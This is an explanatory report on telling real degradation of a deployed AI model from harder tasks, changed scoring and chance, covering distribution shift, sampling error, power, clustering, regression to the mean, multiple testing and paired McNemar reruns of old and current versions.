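# When a deployed AI model suddenly does worse: telling degradation from harder tasks and chance

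## Four explanations for one drop in performance

A deployed AI model is one that people use for real work, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or a program that sorts medical images. The organisation that runs it often tracks a success rate, the share of tasks that an automatic test, a reviewer or the users judged correct. That rate can fall because the model got worse, the requests got harder, the test got stricter or the week was unlucky. Users may suspect that the company has quietly made the model worse, and they are sometimes right, but the success rate alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

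In this report, a *drop* is a fall in a deployed system's measured success rate between two periods. *Degradation* is the narrower case in which the served system now does worse on the same tasks. The served system includes both the model and the *harness*, the software between the model and its users. The harness includes the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before any request), the tools the model can use, the handling of its memory and the default settings. A change to any of these can cause degradation even if the model itself stays the same.

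### What the success rate averages

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday although nobody has changed anything. A task therefore has a chance of success, not a fixed outcome. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) calls this chance the expected success rate and uses it as one measure of how difficult a question is for a particular model. The success rate of the whole service is the average of these chances over the tasks that arrive:

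S = Σ p(x) · s(x)

Here p(x) is the share of incoming tasks that are of type x, and s(x) is the chance of success on such a task. That chance has two ingredients of its own, namely the answers the system tends to give and the rule for accepting them. If a(y|x) is the chance that the system responds to x with answer y, and c(x, y) is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, then

s(x) = Σ a(y|x) · c(x, y)

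The four explanations follow from these two lines. If the system's answers get worse, a has changed, which is degradation. If different tasks arrive, p has changed. If the checker starts to reject answers it used to accept, c has changed. The fourth explanation is chance, because nobody observes S itself. Operators see only the share of successes among a limited number of tasks, and that share varies around S even when p, a and c stay the same.

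Chance has two parts, the luck of which tasks arrive and *run-to-run variation*, which is the difference between a system's results on the same task when nothing has changed. NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute, separates the two in benchmark data. A group of language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models were fairly consistent from one attempt to the next, but the questions differed a lot from each other. On the logical arguments, the models were less consistent between attempts and the questions were more alike. Tasks with the same average score can therefore have different main sources of noise.

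The scoring rule deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, since it includes things few people think of as scoring, such as how many attempts count. According to *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, a model that usually fails a question on its first try may still do well on it if it gets more tries. If an assistant has a 40% chance of success on each of three independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 78%. If a team switches from accepting the best of three attempts to counting only the first, the reported rate on that task will fall from 78% to 40%, even though the assistant is just as good as before.

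### An example: from 70% to 62%

A coding assistant solves 140 of 200 tasks (70%) in one week and 124 of 200 (62%) the next. Suppose that 150 of the first week's tasks were easy and 50 were hard, and that the assistant solved 80% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones.

Several histories lead to 124:

| What happened in week two | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
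| (Week one, for comparison) | 120 of 150 | 20 of 50 | 140 |
| More hard tasks, same assistant | 88 of 110 | 36 of 90 | 124 |
| Same mix, assistant worse on everything | 108 of 150 | 16 of 50 | 124 |
| Same mix, assistant worse on hard tasks only | 120 of 150 | 4 of 50 | 124 |

When more hard tasks arrive, the mix moves from 75% easy and 25% hard to 55% easy and 45% hard, but the assistant still solves 80% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones. When the assistant gets worse on everything, the mix stays the same and both rates fall by eight points, to 72% and 32%. The overall success rate drops from 70% to 62% in both cases, so the total alone can't distinguish them.

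Sorting the tasks into easy and hard helps, but different causes can still produce the same results. Suppose the tasks and the assistant stay the same, but someone adds a few checks to the automatic tests. The new checks reject 12 solutions to easy tasks and 4 solutions to hard ones that would have passed the week before. The assistant now passes 108 of 150 easy tasks and 16 of 50 hard ones, the same figures as for an assistant that got worse on everything. Chance could also have produced these figures, and we can calculate how likely that is with samples of 200.

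A system's overall success rate can drop even as the system improves. If the assistant rose to 84% on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones while hard tasks grew to 60% of the total, its overall rate would be 60%, ten points below where it started. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers gave their coding agents longer and more complex tasks over the year, while success rates generally rose within several categories of difficulty. An outsider who saw only the overall success rate for those months would learn little about the agents.

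### Ways for tasks to change

The standard terms for changed tasks come from work on classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples and then label new ones. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) defines dataset shift as a difference in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs between training and use, as when a spam filter receives new kinds of spam. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found that researchers had been using one name for different things, and that published definitions of "covariate shift" contradicted each other. The definitions they proposed in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* have lasted, and they also apply to a deployed assistant if one compares two periods of use instead of training and use. Here, *distribution shift* means any change in the tasks a system receives or in what counts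 as the right answer to them.

*Covariate shift* means that the mix of tasks x changes while the right answer y to each task stays the same, so P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision system that was trained on daytime pictures and has to work at night. Pedestrians look different in the night pictures, but the system should still label them as pedestrians.

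*Concept shift* means that the right answer to the same task changes. For example, someone asks the coding assistant, in the same words as last week, for a function that takes a payment through a provider's current interface. If the provider replaced that interface over the weekend, last week's correct code is now wrong. This resembles changed scoring, since the verdict c(x, y) on the same answer flips in both cases. In a concept shift, though, the verdict flips because the world changed and the checker correctly reflects that, whereas in changed scoring only the checker changed. Amos Storkey's chapter in the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues has a category close to changed scoring, "domain shift", for changes in measurement.

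Moreno-Torres and colleagues define concept shift as a change in P(y|x) while P(x) stays the same. They mention cases where both change at once only for completeness, as rarer and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, see such cases as common and treat real shifts as mixtures of both types. Their view is surely closer to the truth for a live assistant, because users' requests change in the same weeks as the software libraries they use. However, one can compare the right answers of two periods only on tasks that occur in both. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) makes this point formally, stating that the usual definition of concept shift has no definite value where the two sets of inputs do not cover the same range. If nobody asked for payment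 code in the first week, there is no right answer from that week to compare with later ones.

### Harder for everyone, or only for this model

None of these definitions includes difficulty, which is what matters for a drop in performance. A covariate shift can be harmless. If users switch from easy Python tasks to equally easy JavaScript tasks, the success rate may not change. The shift becomes a problem when the system fails the new tasks more often, and then it matters whether others fail them too.

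A *difficulty shift* is a distribution shift towards tasks that comparable solvers also fail more often. A *model-specific shift* is a distribution shift towards tasks on which this model is weak but comparable solvers are not. The comparable solvers should be other models of similar strength, because human judgement is a poor substitute. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, NIST found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for 22 language models.

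The best-known demonstration of a difficulty shift comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Existing classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new images. Degradation can't explain the drop, because the classifiers were the same programs on both sets, and chance accounts for only about one point in either direction with 10,000 images. Either the new images were harder, or a decade of tuning against the old test set had inflated the old scores. Recht and colleagues note that it is unclear how to separate these explanations with a single classifier. Comparing many classifiers makes it possible. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and the later models, which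 had the most opportunity to adapt to the old set, lost less accuracy than the early ones. When the researchers kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, accuracy returned almost exactly to the old levels. The drop therefore probably came from a slight increase in difficulty, which arose even though the researchers tried hard to keep everything the same.

The same data show how to recognise a model-specific weakness. Accuracy on the new images followed accuracy on the old ones along a straight line, roughly 1.11 times the old figure minus 20.2 points. ResNet-152, a widely used network, scored 78.3% on the old set and 67.0% on the new one, close to the 66.7% the line predicts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) defines a model's "effective robustness" as its accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy that other models'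 results predict for it, given its score on the original data. A model well below the line has a specific weakness on the new tasks.

Test designers check single questions with *differential item functioning*. They match test-takers on overall ability and then look for questions that one group still passes more often than the other. If a gap remains after matching, performance on that question depends on something other than the ability it is supposed to measure. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies this method to a safety benchmark, with groups that include 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic.

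In the coding example, suppose a few rival assistants had attempted the same two batches of tasks. If they also fell from about 70% to about 62%, the tasks got harder. If they stayed at 70%, either the new tasks were especially hard for this assistant or the assistant itself degraded. Telling these two apart requires running the assistant's earlier version on the new tasks.

*Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) describes an agent pipeline in which one model reviews another's attempts to fix faults in real software. The same pipeline resolved 33 of 52 tasks in one batch (63%) and 17 of 47 in the next (36%). The paper attributes the drop to harder tasks, and other configurations also did worst on the last batch. That is decent support for difficulty, but results from batches of about fifty tasks can vary a good deal by chance, and variants of one team's system are not independent solvers.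 The earlier rise from 53% to 63% is harder to interpret. The researchers were improving the pipeline at the time but believe the tasks were also getting easier, so they don't attribute the rise to either cause.

A shift in difficulty is one kind of distribution shift, so the common question of whether a drop is due to "distribution shift or difficulty" draws a loose contrast. Cai and colleagues, for instance, list a larger share of harder but familiar examples as one way a shift in inputs lowers performance. People who ask the question usually want to know whether the tasks became harder for every model or merely unfamiliar to this one. They can find out by looking at other models' results on the same tasks.

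### Why the answer matters

Different causes call for different repairs. If the system degraded, the operator can restore the earlier version. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, complained that it had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, 2026) traces the complaints to three changes in the harness: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep answers short. The API, through which programmers call the models directly, was unaffected. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April.

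Rolling back to the old version doesn't help if the tasks got harder. In the coding example, if the change in task mix caused the drop, the old version would also solve about 62% of the second week's tasks, and the team would lose any improvements in the new version. A stronger model, smaller tasks, or more human review might help instead. If the scoring changed, the remedy is to score both weeks' answers by the same rule. If there was a concept shift, adding up-to-date documentation to the prompt may be enough.

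A drop in performance can also have several causes at once. OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent Codex in autumn 2025, and the team's report, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), found that no single large fault explained them. It did find several small ones, including slight performance problems on older hardware. Users were also connecting more tools, and a growing share of sessions ran so long that the software had to summarise the conversation and restart from the summary, which lowers accuracy each time. The long sessions don't fit neatly into one category. They are harder tasks, but the summarising is part of the harness, and the feature itself encouraged people to continue.

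It also helps to know whether the system got worse at one skill or at all of them. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) observe in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* that performance rarely decays uniformly when machine-learning models move to new settings, and that some subgroups can lose a lot while others lose nothing. An average can hide these losses. If a skill makes up 5% of the tasks and the assistant's success at it halves from 70% to 35%, the overall rate falls by less than two points. People who rely on that skill will notice at once, even though the drop may never show on the dashboard. Anthropic's length instruction passed several weeks of internal testing without a visible regression, but when the company ran a broader set of evaluations, one of them showed a 3% drop.

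A drop across all skills suggests a common cause, such as a lower default level of reasoning. But widespread complaints are weaker evidence of a common cause than they seem. Anthropic's three changes each affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, and together they looked like one broad, erratic decline.

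## How large a drop chance alone can produce

The coding assistant's success rate fell from 70% to 62%, with each figure based on a sample of 200 tasks. Success rates from samples of that size move by several points from week to week even when nothing has changed.

### The standard error of a drop

Score each task 1 if the assistant solves it and 0 if it doesn't. If the true success rate is S, a single score has variance S(1 − S), where variance means the average squared distance from the mean. Averaging n independent scores divides that variance by n. The square root of the result is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

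SE = √( S(1 − S) / n )

The true rate S is unknown, so in practice people use the measured rate in its place. The standard error is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points, for the first week and √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200), or 3.4 points, for the second.

To get the standard error of the drop, add the two variances and take the square root. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses this rule for two models that answered different sets of questions, and two weeks of live traffic are in the same position:

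SE of the drop = √( 0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 200 ) ≈ 4.7 points

The drop of 8 points is therefore about 1.7 standard errors. If the true rate had not changed, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear in about 9% of such pairs of weeks. This is a two-sided p-value of 0.09, and most researchers call a difference statistically significant only when the p-value is below 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 17 points to a rise of about 1.

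An operator who worries only about drops could use a one-sided test, which counts only changes in that direction. The p-value would then be 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of test to check whether a cheaper way of running a model has hurt it. A one-sided test is fair if the operator chose it before seeing the data, but if the verdict depends on a choice made afterward, the evidence is weak.

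A small p-value would rule out only chance, leaving the other three explanations. The same arithmetic also applies to the number of hard tasks. In the version of the example where more hard tasks arrived, their number rose from 50 to 90 out of 200. That rise is more than four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck, even though the resulting drop in the success rate could be.

### How many tasks a week it takes

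A p-value of 0.09 doesn't show that the assistant is fine, because 200 tasks a week may be too few to reveal a real decline. The chance that a test detects a real change of a given size is its *power*, and 80% is the customary target. To count as significant at the 5% level, the measured drop has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true drop has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting the true drop d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives the number of tasks needed in each week:

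n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ S₁(1 − S₁) + S₂(1 − S₂) ] / d²

Detecting a fall from 70% to 62% takes about 550 tasks a week. Detecting a fall from 70% to 67% takes about 3,750, because the number of tasks needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drop. Tightening the significance level from 5% to 1% raises the 550 tasks to about 810, because the formula's multiplier at 80% power rises from 7.85 to 11.68, according to *The experimental design of postmortem studies*.

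With only 200 tasks a week, a team has about a 40% chance of detecting a true fall from 70% to 62%. The fall would have to be about 13 points for that chance to reach 80%.

### The luck of the tasks and the luck of the run

The 4.7 points combine the luck of which tasks arrived with run-to-run variation. Miller splits the variance of a score accordingly. With s(x) as the chance of success on a task of type x, as before,

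S(1 − S) = variance of s(x) across tasks + average of s(x)(1 − s(x))

The first term comes from chance in which tasks were drawn, and the second from variation between runs. Wang (2025) calls them data noise and prediction noise in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*.

Suppose that in week one every easy task had an 80% chance of success and every hard one 40%. The luck of the tasks then contributes 0.03 to the variance and the luck of the attempts 0.18, for a total of 0.21, or 0.70 × 0.30. If instead the assistant solves 70% of the tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest, all of the 0.21 comes from the luck of the tasks. The standard error of the week's rate is 3.2 points in both cases, so an operator can calculate it without knowing how much of the variance comes from each source.

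The split does determine how much repetition helps, because running each task ten times divides only the second term by ten. That would cut the standard error from 3.2 points to about 1.5 in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second. NIST makes a related distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider population they come from. A team can ignore chance variation in which tasks were drawn if it only wants to know how the assistant does on last week's 200 tasks, but not if it is comparing two weeks with different tasks.

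Some teams try to remove the noise by lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At zero, the model always chooses the most likely word. Miller advises against this because a task with a 60% chance of success may become one that always succeeds, and a task with a 40% chance one that always fails, which moves the randomness into the differences between tasks. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total was about the same.

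### Why identical requests get different answers

In principle, a model at temperature zero should give the same answer to the same request every time, but in practice it often doesn't. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the varying answers to batching, and rejects the explanation many engineers had assumed, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one user's answer can change with the number of other people using the service.

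The lab sent the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. The lab's improved version was slower, taking 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later implementation.

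*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the graphics chips also changes answers, most of all in models that reason at length before answering. Kübler and colleagues put the largest accuracy differences in that work at 9%. If a provider moves traffic to different chips and results get worse on average, that counts as degradation, but users can rarely tell it from ordinary variation because they don't know which machine answered.

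### How much agents vary

Agents work through many steps, so a trivial difference early on can decide whether they succeed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran six combinations of model and harness ten times each, at two temperature settings, on 500 real software faults. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature to zero didn't help. It lowered one agent's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%, and that agent's results varied just as much as before.

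They also traced how two runs at temperature zero diverged on a task that involved changing part of Django, a web framework. The runs matched for 93 tokens, then one wrote that it would "search for" the relevant code and the other that it would "check" the source. The first looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

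These measurements allow a rough estimate of the split for a coding agent. One agent, Devstral-2 in a simple harness, averaged 63.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. For 500 fresh tasks, the formula gives a total standard error of about 2.2 points. Run-to-run variation therefore made up about a quarter of the variance, and differences in which tasks were drawn made up the rest.

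*WatchPoint* (2026) supports a similar figure. Two runs of the same coding model at temperature zero gave different verdicts on 113 of 980 tasks, or 11.5%. If the same share of the coding assistant's 200 tasks flipped at random, 23 results would change. Some would improve and others worsen, so the net change would typically be about 5 tasks, or 2.4 points. An 8-point drop between two runs of the same 200 tasks would be more than three times that. Between two weeks of different tasks, chance produces a gap of that size about one time in eleven. Paired tests such as McNemar's make use of the lower noise when the tasks are the same.

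Some recent systems behave more consistently when they repeat a task. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 tasks on a computer desktop five times each. It got full marks on 42 tasks in all five runs and on 6 tasks in none, so only two tasks varied. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took the same sequence of actions in all five runs of each question at temperature zero, while Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3 different sequences. Even with a more consistent system, weekly success rates vary almost as much, because chance still affects which tasks come up each week.

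Open-ended work can vary much more than these pass-or-fail results suggest. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. Results varied more between identical runs than between the pairings' averages, and comparisons based on three runs of each pairing favoured the weaker one 28 to 44% of the time. They also warn that teams can't hold a hosted model constant, because its provider may change the hardware or software behind the same name. Some of the variation they measured may therefore come from such changes.

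### Tasks that come in clusters

The formulas so far treat the 200 tasks as independent, but live tasks seldom are. If one user sends fifteen requests about the same project and the assistant misunderstands that project, it will probably fail most of them. Those failures carry less information than the same number of failures from different users.

The usual correction is to divide the number of tasks by the *design effect*:

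effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of tasks per cluster, and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (all succeed or fail together). Suppose the coding assistant's 200 tasks come from 40 users with five tasks each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is then 2.2, so the 200 tasks give about as much information as 91 independent ones. The standard error of the drop rises from 4.7 to 7.0 points, and the p-value from 0.09 to about 0.25.

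Clusters of uneven size add more noise. If one user sends 60 of the 200 tasks and everyone else sends one, the design effect with the same correlation is about 6.3, although the average user sends fewer than two tasks. Part of the extra noise cancels if the same users bring similar work in both weeks, so a heavy user who appears in only one week is the most misleading case.

The size of the correction varies widely across published benchmarks. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on industrial maintenance, with about 45 variants of each underlying question. The correlation within a group was about 0.9, which left roughly 130 effective questions and made the confidence intervals six times wider. Miller found standard errors three times larger on a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 10% larger on another. Even a tiny correlation can matter when clusters are big. In *Resolution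 Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), the median correlation for the difference between two models' results was only 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject, it implies a design effect of nearly 2.

The hour or machine that tasks share can also affect their results together. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* mentions that pass rates seem to fluctuate with the time of day, probably because the service responds more slowly under load, though the company hasn't measured this effect. It did find that the same model, with the same harness and tasks, scored 6 points higher without memory and processor limits than with strict ones. If a team tightened such limits from one week to the next, its score could drop by several points. The standard error wouldn't account for that drop, and running more tasks wouldn't remove it.

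### Noticing a drop first and testing it afterwards

The p-value of 0.09 assumes that someone picked the two weeks before seeing the results, but teams usually start testing because a week looked bad. If the assistant's true rate stays at 70% and it receives 200 tasks a week, the best and worst of ten weeks will differ by about 10 percentage points on average. Comparing the worst week with the best will therefore often show a large drop even though the true rate hasn't changed.

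A better week will probably also follow the bad one, whatever anyone does. This is *regression to the mean*. An extreme measurement is usually partly luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next one. *The need to control for regression to the mean* explains that this misleads doctors because patients seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst, so they tend to improve afterwards even if the treatment is useless. A team that rewrites the system prompt after a 62% week and sees 69% the next may make the same mistake if it credits the rewrite.

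Significance tests can also exaggerate a real decline. With 200 tasks a week, a measured drop is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds about 9 points. A true 8-point decline therefore passes the test only when chance makes it look larger than it is.

The best protection is to treat the bad week as a reason to investigate, then test the suspicion on tasks that arrive later. Comparing the 62% week with ten earlier weeks instead of one would also make the baseline less dependent on a single lucky week. It would reduce the standard error from 4.7 to about 3.6 points, provided that the tasks and the assistant did not change over those weeks. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends looking at periods without any intervention, or at a control group, to see how much values recover on their own. For an AI service, a control group could be a share of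 traffic that stays on the old prompt.

### Twenty skills and at least one false alarm

Since an average can hide the collapse of a single skill, it is sensible to track skills separately. But each extra test is another opportunity for a false alarm. If nothing has changed and a team tests 20 independent skills at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

On average, one of the 20 skills will appear to have changed. Results for related skills tend to rise and fall together, which usually lowers the 64% somewhat but leaves it far above 5%. Testing the same skill every week similarly raises the chance of a false alarm.

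The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each skill's p-value has to be at or below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it considerably reduces power. A test that would have detected a real decline 80% of the time now detects it only about 41% of the time, and getting back to 80% takes nearly twice as many tasks. For the skill that makes up 5% of the traffic and falls from 70% to 35%, the sample-size formula gives about 28 tasks of that kind a week without the correction, or 560 tasks overall. With the correction, the team needs about 53, or nearly 1,100 overall. The coding assistant's 200 weekly tasks include only about 10 of that kind.

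One less strict procedure, the Holm method, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 20, the next with 0.05 / 19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *Distal outcomes in mixture modeling* notes that it never finds fewer real changes than Bonferroni. However, *Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons* points out that both methods compare the smallest p-value with the same threshold, so they are equally likely to find at least one real change. Holm therefore has almost no advantage when only one skill has broken.

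The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and keeps the expected share of false alarms among all alarms below 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 20, the second smallest with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on, then flags every skill up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. Its advantage in detecting declines is largest when several skills have declined together.

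If a team can easily collect more data, retesting is often better than a strict threshold. The team can flag skills at the 5% level, accept that one of the 20 will probably be a false alarm, and check only the flagged skills on new tasks. A skill that hasn't changed has a 5% chance of failing each test and a 0.25% chance of failing both, the same as under Bonferroni. The second test needs a new baseline as well as new results. Otherwise, one unusually good week at the start would count against the assistant twice.

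## Rerunning the same tasks on the old and the current system

A team that can still run the old version can test for degradation with a *paired rerun*. It gives the old and the current system the same tasks, scores every answer by the same rule and compares the results task by task. Any difference in results then comes from the systems or from run-to-run variation.

In the coding example, the most useful tasks to rerun are the 200 from the second week. If the old version also solves about 62% of them, that suggests the tasks were harder. If it solves about 70%, that suggests degradation. The team should run both versions afresh and ignore the 124 successes on record, because regression to the mean alone could make the old version's new runs look better than that week's poor results.

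Running both versions on the same tasks makes the comparison much more precise, because tasks differ from each other far more than systems do and pairing largely cancels those differences. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which ran coding agents on 642 tasks, the task accounted for 32% of the variance in results, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. Even a small share can matter to users, since a five-point difference in success rate between two harnesses would account for only about 0.3% of the variance.

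### Counting the tasks on which the versions disagree

Suppose the coding team has 400 stored tasks and runs each one once on both versions:

| | Current system solves it | Current system fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system solves it** | 244 | 36 |
| **Old system fails** | 20 | 100 |

The old system solved 280 tasks (70%) and the current one 264 (66%). The 244 tasks that both solved don't affect the difference of 16, which comes from the 36 tasks that only the old system solved and the 20 that only the current one solved.

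Call these two counts b and c. If the two systems have the same true success rate, a task on which they disagree is equally likely to favour either one. The 56 disagreements then behave like 56 tosses of a fair coin, and the p-value is the chance of at least 36 heads:

p = Σ C(b + c, k) · (1/2)^(b + c), summed over k from b to b + c

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The p-value is 0.022. This is the exact one-sided version of a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947, and Kübler and colleagues recommend this version for detecting degradation. A two-sided test would double the p-value to 0.044.

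If the team treated the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be 3.3 points and the one-sided p-value 0.11. The paired standard error is

SE = √( [ (b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)² ] / N )

where N is the number of tasks. That gives 1.9 points, so the same 4-point drop looks like noise in one analysis and like a probable decline in the other.

The exact test is slightly too cautious because the count of heads can only be a whole number. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, favour a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. In the example, this lowers the p-value from 0.022 to about 0.017.

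In the WatchPoint experiment, two runs of one unchanged coding model gave different verdicts on 11.5% of tasks, so the 14% disagreement between the two versions here is not in itself a sign of decline. The evidence for a decline is that more tasks went from pass to fail than from fail to pass. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, therefore advise teams to publish both counts and not just the difference between them. They could not run a paired test on their own data because they had kept only totals.

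They also give a formula for planning. With a disagreement rate r, a two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about

d = 2.8 · √( r / N )

With 400 tasks and 14% disagreement, the smallest detectable drop is 5.2 points. Detecting a 4-point drop would take about 690 tasks, or about 2,130 per version if the two versions attempted different tasks. Both figures assume independent tasks. If many of the 400 come from the same few projects, the design effect applies here too.

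### Drops of a fraction of a point

Kübler and colleagues, who work at Amazon, applied the test mainly to *quantization*, which saves money by storing the model's numbers with fewer bits. They tested three open-weight models (Llama with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Mistral Small with 24 billion) on six public benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. For the 70B model, they left out the mathematics benchmark because a parsing problem had pushed even the baseline score close to zero. That left 20,282 questions, still many more than most product teams have.

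They first reran the 8B model in four ways that should not have affected quality. They repeated the same command, switched the serving software, used one graphics chip instead of eight, and moved to an older type of chip. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the verdicts flipped, but about equally in both directions, and the test flagged none of the four. These reruns show that the method doesn't raise an alarm just because answers change. The table includes two of them alongside some real compressions.

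| Change | Model | Only old correct | Only new correct | Drop (points) | Pooled p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same command again | Llama 8B | 163 | 168 | none | 0.63 |
| Older chips | Llama 8B | 327 | 363 | none | 0.92 |
| 8-bit version (FP8) | Llama 8B | 1,095 | 1,106 | none | 0.60 |
| 8-bit cache | Llama 8B | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.8 | 0.00002 |
| 8-bit cache | Llama 70B | 453 | 395 | 0.3 | 0.025 |
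| 4-bit weights | Llama 8B | 1,816 | 1,378 | 1.7 | below 0.00001 |

The cache holds intermediate results for the text the model has already processed. Compressing it changed about 9% of the 8B model's verdicts and made the model worse. The FP8 version also changed nearly 9% of verdicts but did no measurable harm. A rule that rejects any version with more than 5% changed verdicts would therefore have rejected the FP8 version, while a rule that tolerates drops of up to 2 points would have accepted all the compressed versions in the table.

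The headline result, a detected drop of 0.3 points in the 70B model, has a p-value of 0.025. This is weaker evidence than it looks because Kübler and colleagues tested 13 compressed models in their main comparison, and a Bonferroni correction for 13 tests would require a p-value of about 0.004 or lower. The same change clearly harmed the 8B model, though, so a small real decline is plausible.

A team with several benchmarks also has to combine them into one decision, and there are three ways to do it. The *pooled* test adds up the disagreements from all the benchmarks and treats them as one large set. The *max drop* test takes the benchmark with the largest drop relative to its noise, then simulates how large the worst drop would be if nothing had changed. *Fisher's method* calculates a p-value p₁, p₂, … for each of the T benchmarks and combines them:

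X = −2 · Σ ln(pᵢ)

If nothing has changed, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom. In simulations with up to 20 benchmarks, the pooled test was best at detecting a decline that affected all of them, the max drop test was best when only one had declined, and Fisher's method came in between. For example, an 8B model with 8-bit weights lost only 0.1 points overall, and the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21. But on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, 17 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right, and the max drop test and Fisher's method both gave p-values of about 0.01.

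Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 0.05. This can raise the false-alarm rate to up to 15%, although it was usually lower in their simulations because the tests overlap.

### Shorter test sets and repeated runs

In a paired test, tasks on which the two versions always agree take compute but add no information, so Kübler and colleagues suggest removing them in advance. They ran the 8B model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, with some randomness switched on, and found 5,604 questions on which the verdict never changed. Removing those questions cut the set by almost half but kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit compression and 89% of those caused by the compressed cache.

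This advice needs an exception when a live product suddenly gets worse. The 5,604 questions include some that the model always got right, and a failure by the current system on a task the old one never failed is unusually clear evidence of a new fault. A broken tool might cause such failures. Removing the tasks that both versions always fail is safer.

Software testers can often skip tests that a code change can't affect, but a small edit to a prompt might affect any task. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) makes this point and uses earlier results to choose a subset of tasks that predicts an agent's full score as the agent changes. It measures how well the subset predicts scores, not how well it catches regressions.

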